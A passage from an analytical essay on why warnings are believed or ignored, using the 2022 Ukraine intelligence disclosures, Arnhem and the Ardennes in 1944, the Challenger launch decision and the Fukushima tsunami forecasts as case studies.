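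Blinken believed that exposing Putin's plans had delayed the invasion, and Jones agrees. The evidence is thin. It includes intercepts suggesting that the disclosures disturbed Russian officers, but Putin could have waited for other reasons, and American officials had an interest in crediting their own policy. Gustafson and colleagues reject the idea that releasing intelligence can be part of a strategy to deter an attack. If the disclosures had deterred this one, many people would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong again, just as Israel's Blue-White alert looked needless when no attack came in May 1973.

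Gustafson and colleagues credit the campaign with restoring some of the reputation that the American and British services had lost over Iraq. They also warn that the campaign succeeded only because its forecasts came true, and that Washington has since released claims in which its analysts had low or medium confidence. "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it," one official said. Such claims may win an argument with Moscow, but each one that proves false gives allies another reason to doubt the next warning.

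### What happened to the officials

General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his post in March 2022. Sources told the press that his briefings on the threat had been "insufficient", although Burkhard said the French had considered an invasion among the possibilities. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the attack began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out. He later said he had known the dangers and gone at the Ukrainian government's request. He was still defending his service's record in May 2023.

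Zaluzhny had pressed for preparation, but Zelensky still removed him in February 2024. Gustafson and colleagues trace the dismissal to the same political tensions that had slowed mobilisation. In Russia, according to Christo Grozev of the investigative group Bellingcat, Putin dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers in April 2022 for overly optimistic reports about Ukraine. Putin punished honesty, so their reports may have resembled those Stalin received in 1941.

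### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The intelligence services that correctly predicted the invasion were wrong about how it would go. American agencies expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two at most, The Intercept (2022) reported, and the CIA was planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory. One former senior official said the agency "got it completely wrong". Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called his judgment "a bad assessment".

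The United States secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel from Ukraine because it overestimated Russia. Critics argue that a more accurate estimate would have led Western governments to send more weapons sooner. If they are right, the error may also have made the warning less convincing to Zelensky, who had taken the shortage of advanced weapons as a sign that the danger was not urgent.

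Always believing the services that had been right about the invasion would therefore have been a mistake within days. American officials were reportedly so sure Ukraine would collapse that they offered to evacuate Zelensky. He might have accepted if he had trusted that forecast as much as he should have trusted their warning of the invasion.

The two predictions rested on different kinds of evidence. The Americans had penetrated Russia's leadership and could follow its preparations, but no intercepted plan could show how hard Ukrainians would fight or how well Russian units would perform. Copple counts the prediction of the invasion as a success for American intelligence and a failure for France and Germany. That judgment is fair but incomplete, because the French services had the better estimate of how much Russia would lose in the war. A government with both assessments would have done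 best to accept the American account of Putin's plans along with the French estimate of Russia's losses.

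## Commitment to a plan and reliance on one good source: Arnhem and the Ardennes in 1944

Most of the governments that doubted the American warnings in 2022 could not see the evidence behind them. This was much less of a problem for British and American commanders in the autumn of 1944, because their own services had collected most of the evidence. Their best source was Ultra, intelligence that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park got from decrypted German radio messages. In September one headquarters discounted an Ultra report that cast doubt on an operation it was about to launch. In December Allied staffs had no Ultra report of a coming attack, and many of them concluded that the Germans would not attack.

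### Two panzer divisions near Arnhem

Operation Market Garden began on 17 September 1944. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the 21st Army Group, sent three airborne divisions to seize bridges in the Netherlands so that the British Second Army could cross the Rhine into Germany. The British 1st Airborne Division had to take the farthest bridge, at Arnhem, where the Germans effectively destroyed the division.

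An earlier version of the plan, Comet, used only one division. The day after Montgomery approved it, Ultra revealed a German order sending parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A decrypt on 6 September placed the 9th and the headquarters of II SS Panzer Corps, which commanded both divisions, at Arnhem itself, according to Ritchie's *Arnhem* (2024), a study for the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch.

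Montgomery's intelligence staff, under Brigadier Edgar Williams, seem to have thought that the divisions might never have carried out the order, because the Germans were retreating in such disorder, and that heavy losses had reduced the divisions to a fraction of their strength.

Reports from the Dutch resistance soon reduced the doubt about the order. The resistance reported SS troops moving into barracks and schools around Arnhem, and between 11 and 13 September it identified some of them as part of the 9th. On 14 September a report to the British intelligence service MI6 gave the division's locations just north-east of the town. If Williams thought after the decrypts that there was a 60% chance that the divisions had arrived, and that such Dutch reports were five times as likely if they had arrived as if they had not, his estimate should have risen to about 88%. People watching a barracks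 and codebreakers reading a German order were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Popular accounts often leave out that the Allies acted on the early reports. Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, commander of the Second Army, wanted to cross the Rhine at Wesel, but Montgomery insisted on Arnhem. The British Chiefs of Staff supported Montgomery because they hoped to cut off supplies to the sites from which Germany had just begun firing V-2 missiles at London. On 10 September Montgomery and Dempsey agreed to enlarge the airborne force from one division to three.

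Later warnings did not change the plan. Major General Kenneth Strong, the head of intelligence at Allied supreme headquarters, reported that both divisions had gone to the Netherlands to refit. General Dwight Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, took this report to Montgomery in person and proposed landing a second division at Arnhem. Smith recalled that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

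### Urquhart's photographs

The best-known warning came from Major Brian Urquhart, the intelligence chief of the British Airborne Corps. He told the writer Cornelius Ryan in 1967 that he had received low-level photographs of German tanks near Arnhem and had shown them to the corps commander, Lieutenant General "Boy" Browning. Browning seemed uninterested and questioned whether the tanks worked. Soon afterwards Urquhart's superiors sent him on sick leave on the grounds of nervous exhaustion, according to the blog rafoverlord. Within days he was on his way to rejoin Browning in the Netherlands, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces.

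Urquhart gave himself a larger part in his memoirs twenty years later, writing that he had asked for the photographs to convince Browning. Ritchie doubts this. The squadron's low-level cameras pointed forward, which suited fixed targets such as bridges, and its records show no low-level flight in search of tanks.

But the photographs existed. Anthony Hibbert, a brigade major who fought at Arnhem, also remembered seeing them, and in 2014 a matching image turned up in a collection at Wageningen University. Brian Fuge, a Spitfire pilot, had taken it from high altitude on 12 September over a forest a few miles north of Arnhem. Ritchie thinks Urquhart saw enlargements of Fuge's pictures and mistook them for low-level shots.

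The tanks in the picture did not belong to the SS divisions. They included Panzer IIIs, which front-line units no longer used, and early Panzer IVs with short guns. Ritchie concludes that they probably came from a Luftwaffe training regiment that was about to move south. American paratroopers met the regiment's tanks near Son, far from Arnhem, on the first day of the operation, and the crews fled under air attack.

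So Browning had asked a sensible question. Urquhart was right to worry about the SS divisions, but the decrypts and the Dutch reports were much better evidence of them than his photographs. Browning had also been open about the danger, telling senior officers of the 1st Airborne Division on 7 September that the panzer corps was thought to be refitting in the area. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to capture the bridge, remembered the briefing but heard no more about the corps in later ones. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he wrote after the war.

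### The price of believing

The Allies had proposed and cancelled many airborne operations that summer, and they postponed Comet twice before replacing it. Montgomery wanted to reach Germany before the Americans and thought a single thrust could end the war in 1944. After 10 September, anyone who kept warning about the panzer divisions was asking him to abandon or rebuild an operation he had already enlarged to meet the same threat.

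The estimates became more hopeful just as the Dutch reports became more specific, which suggests that this commitment affected how officers judged the evidence. Around 9 September Dempsey wrote in his diary that the enemy seemed determined to hold Arnhem and Nijmegen. On 12 September Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, the intelligence chief of the First Allied Airborne Army, visited the headquarters in Belgium and found officers playing down reports of German activity around the two Dutch cities. The next day a summary within the 1st Airborne Division still warned of some 10,000 troops north of Arnhem, perhaps the remains of one or two panzer divisions. By 14 September the division, which by then had Tasker's information, had adopted "a more optimistic estimate".

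The Allies had some grounds for optimism. They kept identifying German units at the front on the Albert Canal, and inferred that everyone who could fight had been sent there. The training regiment's tanks did go south that week. But this evidence had little bearing on two battered divisions with orders to refit, because an army normally refits its divisions in the rear.

The harm from cancelling should count in setting the action threshold. If Montgomery thought that calling off the operation would lose a chance to end the war, he could reasonably go ahead even if he expected to meet the panzer divisions. But that harm had no bearing on whether the divisions were there. A commander who kept the two judgments separate could have launched the operation and still told Lathbury to plan for experienced troops near the bridge, which would have had almost no downside.

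Williams was right that the divisions were weak. Hardly any tanks were near Arnhem on 17 September, and most of those that later fought there came from Germany or other fronts. But the SS troops were experienced, had trained to fight airborne landings and still had armoured cars and half-tracks. Within a day the Germans also put together units that included trainees, convalescents and sailors. Montgomery later wrote of the panzer corps, "We knew it was there", and admitted that he had misjudged how well it could fight.

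Ritchie thinks the speed of the German response probably did more than anything else to defeat the Allies, and that no intelligence could have predicted it. This is a little generous to the planners, because the Allies had repeatedly met such fast reactions in the Mediterranean and Normandy, as The New York Review of Books points out. Williams himself told its reviewer in 1982 that "the Germans always punished mistakes."

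### Signs of an attack in the Ardennes

On 16 December Hitler attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region of Belgium and Luxembourg, with parts of 28 divisions. A single American corps, the VIII, held some 70 miles of front there, because the Allies had concentrated their troops to the north and south for their own offensives. The Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties, and the attack delayed the Allied timetable by four to six weeks, according to Pogue's 1980 talk *The Ardennes Campaign*.

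Forrest Pogue had studied the surprise for the US Army's official history soon after the war. An assistant went through the intelligence reports that units of every size had issued between 1 September and the attack. Allied staffs had located most of the German units involved, as Pogue wrote in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of that history. The table lists the main signs the staffs saw that autumn.

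| Sign | How Allied staffs explained it | What the Germans were doing |
|---|---|---|
| A new panzer army formed in Westphalia and moved west | It was a reserve to stop the Allied drive on the Ruhr | Preparing their main striking force |
| New divisions arrived opposite the VIII Corps | They were gaining experience on a quiet front before moving elsewhere | Keeping some of them there for the attack |
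| Captured orders demanded strict fuel saving | Germany was running out of fuel | Building up fuel for the attack |
| An order called for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect" | Sabotage teams were in training | Preparing to send men in US uniforms behind Allied lines |
| Prisoners spoke of an attack between 17 and 25 December | A limited attack might come, to raise morale at home | Preparing a full offensive for 16 December |

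The harmless explanations were plausible. The Americans also sent new divisions to quiet sectors to gain experience, and the Ruhr was the obvious place for Germany to defend. The Americans had even been faking troop movements in the VIII Corps sector to draw German divisions there, so German arrivals could look like a sign that the deception was working. But an analyst needed several of these explanations to account for all the signs, while preparations for an offensive would have accounted for every sign.

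Williams came close to the truth when he wrote that if Hitler were still running the war, the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas. But he thought the cautious Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt was in charge. Pogue recalled that Williams's next report began, "How wrong I was".

Commitment to a plan mattered again. General Omar Bradley, whose 12th Army Group included the VIII Corps, wrote that only "an unequivocal indication of impending attack in the Ardennes" could have made him stop his winter offensive. On 12 December his intelligence staff reported, in unusually confident wording, that the German defences were becoming thinner and more brittle. The report was worded that way because Bradley's intelligence chief, Brigadier General Edwin Sibert, thought nobody was reading his reports, and his staff had asked a former journalist, Major Ralph Ingersoll, to make them livelier.

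### Who predicted it

After the war several intelligence chiefs said they had foreseen the Ardennes attack. *The Winter Counteroffensives* tests such claims by whether a warning led the commander to move any troops. Pogue recognised that this test is imperfect, since a commander can ignore a good warning. What the officers wrote before 16 December also matters, because one who listed everything the enemy might do could later point to the item that came true.

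Colonel Benjamin Dickson, the intelligence chief of the US First Army, wrote the most famous estimate on 10 December. He predicted an all-out German counterattack and noticed a build-up near Bitburg, opposite the Ardennes. But he expected the main blow farther north, between Roermond and Schleiden, after the Allies crossed the river Roer. He described the VIII Corps sector as one where the Germans gave new divisions combat experience.

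In another account, reproduced on the blog johnshaplin (2019), a German-speaking woman's report of troops and bridging equipment convinced Dickson on 14 December that the attack would come in the Ardennes, but Sibert rejected this as a hunch. If so, Dickson left it out of his report of 15 December, in which he allowed for a "limited scale offensive" around Christmas and interpreted the arrival of new troops opposite the VIII Corps as a routine relief. He then went on leave to Paris. He later explained that he was exhausted and had given every warning he could, but his commander, General Courtney Hodges, said Dickson would not have left if he had expected an attack.

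Dickson also recalled that his estimate had led Hodges to ask Bradley for two more divisions, and that Bradley refused. Hodges remembered only that everyone expected the Germans to strike once the Allies crossed the Roer. The First Army's orders fit Hodges's version better, because on 13 December the army took away part of the VIII Corps' reserve for an attack elsewhere.

Strong has a better claim. He wrote in a 1951 letter that every day for at least two weeks he had told the staff at supreme headquarters that the new panzer army might go to Russia, counterattack an Allied advance, or strike through the Ardennes. Smith confirmed that he had sent Strong to warn Bradley in person, and Eisenhower also remembered a warning. Bradley wrote that nobody had warned him, but Strong recalled him saying he knew of the danger and had earmarked divisions to meet it. Smith remembered Bradley's answer as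 "let them come". When news of the attack arrived on 16 December, Smith reminded Bradley that Bradley had been wishing for a counterattack, and Bradley replied that he had not wanted one so big.

This suggests that Bradley heard the warning, accepted the risk and underestimated the size of the attack. Strong may have underestimated it too. In his summary of 17 December, after the offensive had begun, he still treated it mainly as an attempt to divert Allied divisions, according to Weapons and Warfare.

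D'Este, in *December 16, 1944*, calls Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of General George Patton's Third Army, the "lone exception" to the officers deceived by the German build-up. On 9 December Koch warned Patton of a possible large attack just north of the Moselle, which would threaten the Third Army's flank. According to Quinn (2013), in *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944*, only five of the fifteen German tank divisions known to be in the west were in contact with Allied forces, and Koch calculated that the Germans could attack there with a two-to-one advantage.

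Quinn's article draws on Koch's own later book, and the Third Army's reports from those days are less impressive. By 13 December the Third Army was predicting a counteroffensive between Aachen and Düren, well north of the Ardennes. Both accounts can be true if Koch briefed Patton on the danger of an attack in the Ardennes but thought one elsewhere more likely. He would then deserve credit for raising the danger, but not for predicting the attack.

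### Ultra's silence

Hitler banned radio transmissions about the plan and forbade anyone to discuss it without permission, on pain of death, according to Indiana Military. He gave it a defensive-sounding code name, "Watch on the Rhine". Ground units in the assembly area kept complete radio silence and moved at night, and security patrols could dismiss careless commanders on the spot (EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025)). The Germans did not know that the Allies were reading their messages, but these precautions kept the plan out of Ultra.

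Allied staffs had grown used to learning the enemy's intentions from Ultra. Pogue found that prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had given a good picture of the build-up, but that analysts explained it away because they assumed Ultra would have revealed an attack. Adolph Rosengarten, the First Army's Ultra officer, wrote that clues from other sources "were not heeded as no clues came from Ultra", according to the US Army War College's War Room.

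Suppose an analyst judged from other signs that there was a 40% chance of a major attack. If Ultra normally revealed nine such attacks in ten, the absence of a warning from it would lower the estimate to about 6%. If German radio discipline meant that Ultra would reveal only one in five, the estimate would fall only to about 35%. In 1973 Israeli leaders were reassured by listening devices that were switched off, whereas in 1944 Ultra was working but the Germans had stopped sending the most important messages by radio.

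The Allies had some chance of noticing this. In early November supreme headquarters reported that nobody had heard of the Fifth Panzer Army for some weeks. The silence could have meant that the army was resting or that it was hiding.

Ultra also contained signs of the offensive, and the head of MI6 submitted a report on them on 28 December (The National Archives, *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes*). Peter Calvocoressi, who headed air intelligence in the Bletchley section that interpreted decrypts, later said that his colleagues had suspected an attack, partly because of increased railway traffic. They did not tell supreme headquarters, because drawing broad conclusions was headquarters' job, according to the blog siginthistorian (2025). The all-clear therefore rested partly on Bletchley's failure to pass on its suspicions.

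Overreliance on Ultra was also a convenient excuse. After the war, Sibert told Pogue that the Allies had lost a source too secret to name, and that Pogue would not blame him if he knew about it. About a week later Pogue told Smith, who by then headed the CIA, that this did not excuse the intelligence chiefs, because they had the information and did not give it to the commanders. At the First Army, Dickson disliked outside sources and gave his Ultra officer other duties, so excessive faith in Ultra can hardly explain that headquarters' mistakes.

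Where the explanation does hold, the miss came from too much trust as well as too little. Staffs accepted a false all-clear and so rejected true warnings from prisoners and patrols. This is the neglected route to a miss in the trust-by-message table. People make a similar mistake when they overlook a prescribing error because their software gives no alert, though Ultra's reports came from human codebreakers and interpreters. Williams's staff had discounted Ultra in September, when its reports cast doubt on their plan. A fixed level of trust in the source cannot explain both errors. Selective adherence fits better, since in both months the staffs reached the conclusion that let their offensive go ahead.

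### Planning for an attack without expecting it

After Koch's briefing on 9 December, Patton told his staff, "We'll be in a position to meet whatever happens." Quinn writes that Patton kept his plan to advance towards Frankfurt but ordered outline plans for a threat to the north. When Eisenhower met his commanders at Verdun on 19 December, Patton prepared to turn north with six divisions and attack on 22 or 23 December. *Prelude to Victory*, another chapter of the US Army's official history, says his troops reached the surrounded Americans at Bastogne around 27 December.

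Patton did not have to believe that the attack was coming to justify planning for it, because planning took only some staff officers' time and tied up no troops. If facing a real attack without a plan would be 200 times as bad as drawing up a plan for nothing, planning was worthwhile at any probability of attack above about 0.5%. Bradley required an unequivocal indication of an attack before giving up a whole offensive, which was a much bigger step. That standard was too strict for smaller steps, such as leaving the VIII Corps its full reserve.

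It is hard to say how much time Koch's warning saved. The offensive had not struck Patton's army directly, and Bradley had already told Patton on 18 December that the situation was worse than they had thought. Eisenhower and Bradley also reacted quickly, sending two armoured divisions towards the Ardennes on the day of the attack. But although supreme headquarters had been trying since 20 November to assemble a reserve corps, it had only two airborne divisions in reserve on the Continent, and both were refitting at Reims.

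Patton's planning helped the Allies recover from the surprise, but it did not help the troops in the Ardennes, where the Germans drove back five American divisions. The Allies could recover because they had ground to give up and several days to bring in other forces.

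## Who must prove what: engineers' warnings before Challenger and Fukushima

Allied intelligence officers in 1944 were trying to discover a plan that German commanders already knew. But nobody knew in January 1986 whether the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* would hold, or in 2008 how high a tsunami might reach at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The engineers who raised the alarm had test results, calculations and a few past cases, but no shuttle had ever broken up in flight and no tsunami had ever wrecked a nuclear plant. So their warnings were more like an algorithm's forecast than a spy's report.

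### The seals and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch each shuttle. The Utah company Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up. If both failed, hot gas could burn through the joint and destroy the shuttle. Cold makes rubber stiff, so a cold ring might move into place too slowly to stop the gas. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold ring instead of a warm one to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

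The strongest evidence came from a flight in January 1985, which launched after days of exceptional cold in Florida. Engineers calculated that its O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) at launch. Gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and left the grease behind it jet black.

Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson then squeezed an O-ring between two plates and moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes, according to a paper Boisjoly co-wrote (Robison et al., 2002). But four test motors had fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and their seals had held.

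### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

*Challenger* was due to launch at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January. The afternoon before, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. A later forecast gave a low of 22°F, and 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The Presidential Commission on the accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, used testimony to reconstruct what followed.

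In a first call at 5:45 pm, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior there, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

The main call began at 8:45 pm. Boisjoly presented the evidence about the blackened grease and the stiffening rubber. One participant asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data on the rings' resilience since October. Another participant pointed out that gas had also passed a primary ring on a flight with O-rings at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had shown far more leakage. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching with O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature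 on any earlier flight.

NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He later agreed that he might have said such a limit could delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that Thiokol's recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against its advice. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, said he could not recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

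The break lasted half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed his photographs again, but both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. They argued that O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out, and that the back-up ring would seal if the primary ring did not.

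At about 11 pm Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials responsible for the final launch decision did not hear of Thiokol's objections.

*Challenger* took off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C). A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Thiokol later calculated that the joint had been at 16°F (−9°C), according to a 1986 US House committee report.

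### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Before a normal launch, a contractor had to show that its part of the shuttle was ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. He could not prove that the motor would fail, so he changed his recommendation.

No engineer could honestly have supplied that proof, because cold joints do not always fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of *Challenger*'s own joints held on the day of the disaster.

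Moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose everyone on the call had put the chance of disaster at 13%. They would have postponed the launch if their rule was to fly only when the chance was below 1%, but gone ahead if their rule was to stop only when it was above 95%.

A similar dispute arose the next morning over ice on the launch pad, though ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the shuttle was safe to fly. If the builder has to prove safety, that statement is a refusal, but NASA's director of shuttle engineering, Horace Lamberth, did not hear it as a "no-go". The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also thought NASA appeared to be asking for proof that launching was dangerous.

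Some participants denied that the burden of proof had moved. Robison and colleagues note that Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, remembered the teleconference as much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy argued that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. He was probably sincere, but his sincerity shows only that he did not believe the engineers had established any extra risk.

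During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, raised a different limit with Mulloy. He said he understood the boosters to be qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool even during hours of extreme cold. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

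Mulloy had a fair point about the proposed limit of 53°F. It was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and nobody had shown that the seals became unsafe just below it. But that did not show that 26°F was safe.

### The flights without damage

Seven earlier flights had shown heat damage or leaking gas at the O-rings in the joints between booster segments. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so comparing only those flights made it seem that cold didn't matter.

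The link between cold and O-ring damage appears when the undamaged flights are included, because they provide nearly all the evidence that warm launches usually went well. The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

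In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 earlier flights to fit a curve relating temperature to O-ring trouble, then estimated how likely such trouble was to end in disaster. At 31°F (−1°C), which they gave as the forecast launch temperature, they estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2% at 60°F (16°C). By these figures, waiting for a warmer day was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

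The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, where there were no data. The statisticians also knew which cause to examine, while the engineers, before the accident, suspected others as well. These included a change in the putty that protected the joints and a higher air pressure in the leak tests, which could push the primary ring out of position. But a rough estimate would have been enough, since even 3% would have been a very high risk to accept to avoid a short delay.

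### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that a single scatterplot of temperature against O-ring damage would have prevented the launch. The 13 charts Thiokol sent gave launch temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, and no chart showed how damage varied with temperature.

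Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data for such a plot. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but had received nothing. They add that Tufte's plot mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ widely. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at 53°F. Tufte also scored every kind of damage, whereas the engineers specifically feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.

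Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, but Tufte's count of the temperatures supports him on the main point. It also casts doubt on a claim by Dalal and his co-authors that a plot of the seven damaged flights played an important part in the teleconference. They made the claim in the introduction that Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. If the charts gave only two temperatures, the participants probably never saw that plot, though they may have reasoned in much the same way.

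NASA and Thiokol could have made the full comparison, and the commission faulted both for not doing so. Tufte claims that nobody would then have dared to launch, but he assumes that a serious risk would have been enough to stop the managers. A manager who wanted proof of failure could have seen the best possible chart and still answered that the shuttle would probably be fine, which could have been true even by the statisticians' later estimate.

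### Bad management or a new normal

The commission blamed the launch on poor communication and management. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". According to NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, the commission concluded that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

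The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, engineers and managers had found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flown again. Each decision made the next one easier, until they no longer treated damage as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

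The record of the O-rings fits her description well. The designers had expected no erosion, but a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, eroded by 0.053 inches. By March 1984 Marshall had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. In a test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

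Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next turn seem safer. The commission therefore described much of the same drift as Vaughan. They disagree more about what would have prevented the launch. If bad communication was the main cause, telling senior officials about the teleconference would have been enough. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched had he known of the 53°F limit. If Vaughan is right, those officials might have seen the warning as one more booster problem that the experts had resolved.

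Thomas said this after the disaster, when it was easy to say. Officials' actions before the disaster support Vaughan more strongly. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall showed NASA headquarters the full history of O-ring erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. That December, seven weeks before he argued against the launch, McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system.

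Her account fits the managers better than the engineers who worked on the seals. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a memo about the neglected seal work with "HELP!", and he later told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. Briefings also left out information as they moved up to senior reviews. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing stated that low temperature made leaks more likely, but the one-page version for NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature.

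### A calculated wave at Fukushima

Thiokol's managers had one evening to decide, while the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had years. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 15 metres high into TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The main buildings, which housed emergency power equipment, stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water cut the power needed to cool the reactors, and three melted down.

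In 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion estimated a 20% chance that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan within 30 years. Its experts had counted three such earthquakes in about 400 years, or one every 133 years on average. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. The experts put the 30-year chance for any one stretch of the trench at about 6%.

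No such earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima itself, but the experts included that stretch because they thought the trench was similar along its whole length. Critics preferred to plan for earthquakes that had already happened in each area. TEPCO had done this in 2002, calculating a maximum wave of 5.7 metres at the plant, a figure it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009.

In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated how high a tsunami could be if the government's experts were right. It moved a model of an 1896 earthquake, which had struck farther north, to the sea off Fukushima and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Some reports, including JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), wrongly attribute the wave height to the government's assessment.

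TEPCO's managers noted that experts disagreed about the assessment and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. They took no protective measures in the meantime, according to Greens Japan (2025), a political party that criticised the company's later victory in court.

TEPCO's request for a study was reasonable. A sea wall high enough to stop such a wave would have been expensive, but the company also had cheaper options, such as making the rooms with emergency power equipment watertight. By doing nothing until the study was finished, it in effect acted as if the danger had been ruled out.

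Doubt about the forecast didn't justify that. A 6% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. If TEPCO had given the government's experts only a 10% chance of being right, and no other theory predicted such a wave, the annual risk would still have been about 1 in 5,000. The international target for existing nuclear plants was less than one case of severe core damage per reactor in 10,000 years. The real risk was lower to the extent that some of these earthquakes would have produced waves too small to flood the site, but it was still too high to set aside for years.

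### Was the wave foreseeable?

In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and concluded that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

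Most of the later court rulings went the other way, though the courts were answering different questions. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the state did not have to compensate people who had lived near the plant, by a vote of 3 to 1 according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The majority reasoned that the actual earthquake was so much larger than the forecast one that defences based on the forecast would probably not have kept the water out. It therefore did not need to decide whether anyone could have foreseen a dangerous wave.

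A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court found that the company could have completed protective measures in about two years. TEPCO had already made some rooms at Fukushima watertight, as other operators had done at their plants (The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022)).

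The executives won both main cases in 2025. On 5 March the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal of two of them on criminal charges. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda said the outcome was expected given earlier Japanese rulings on negligence. On 6 June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. It held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

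The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, because earthquakes and tsunamis remain impossible to predict (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). His objection is strong if "predict" means naming a date. A forecast of a rare event will almost never seem urgent, because it gives the event a low probability in any given year.

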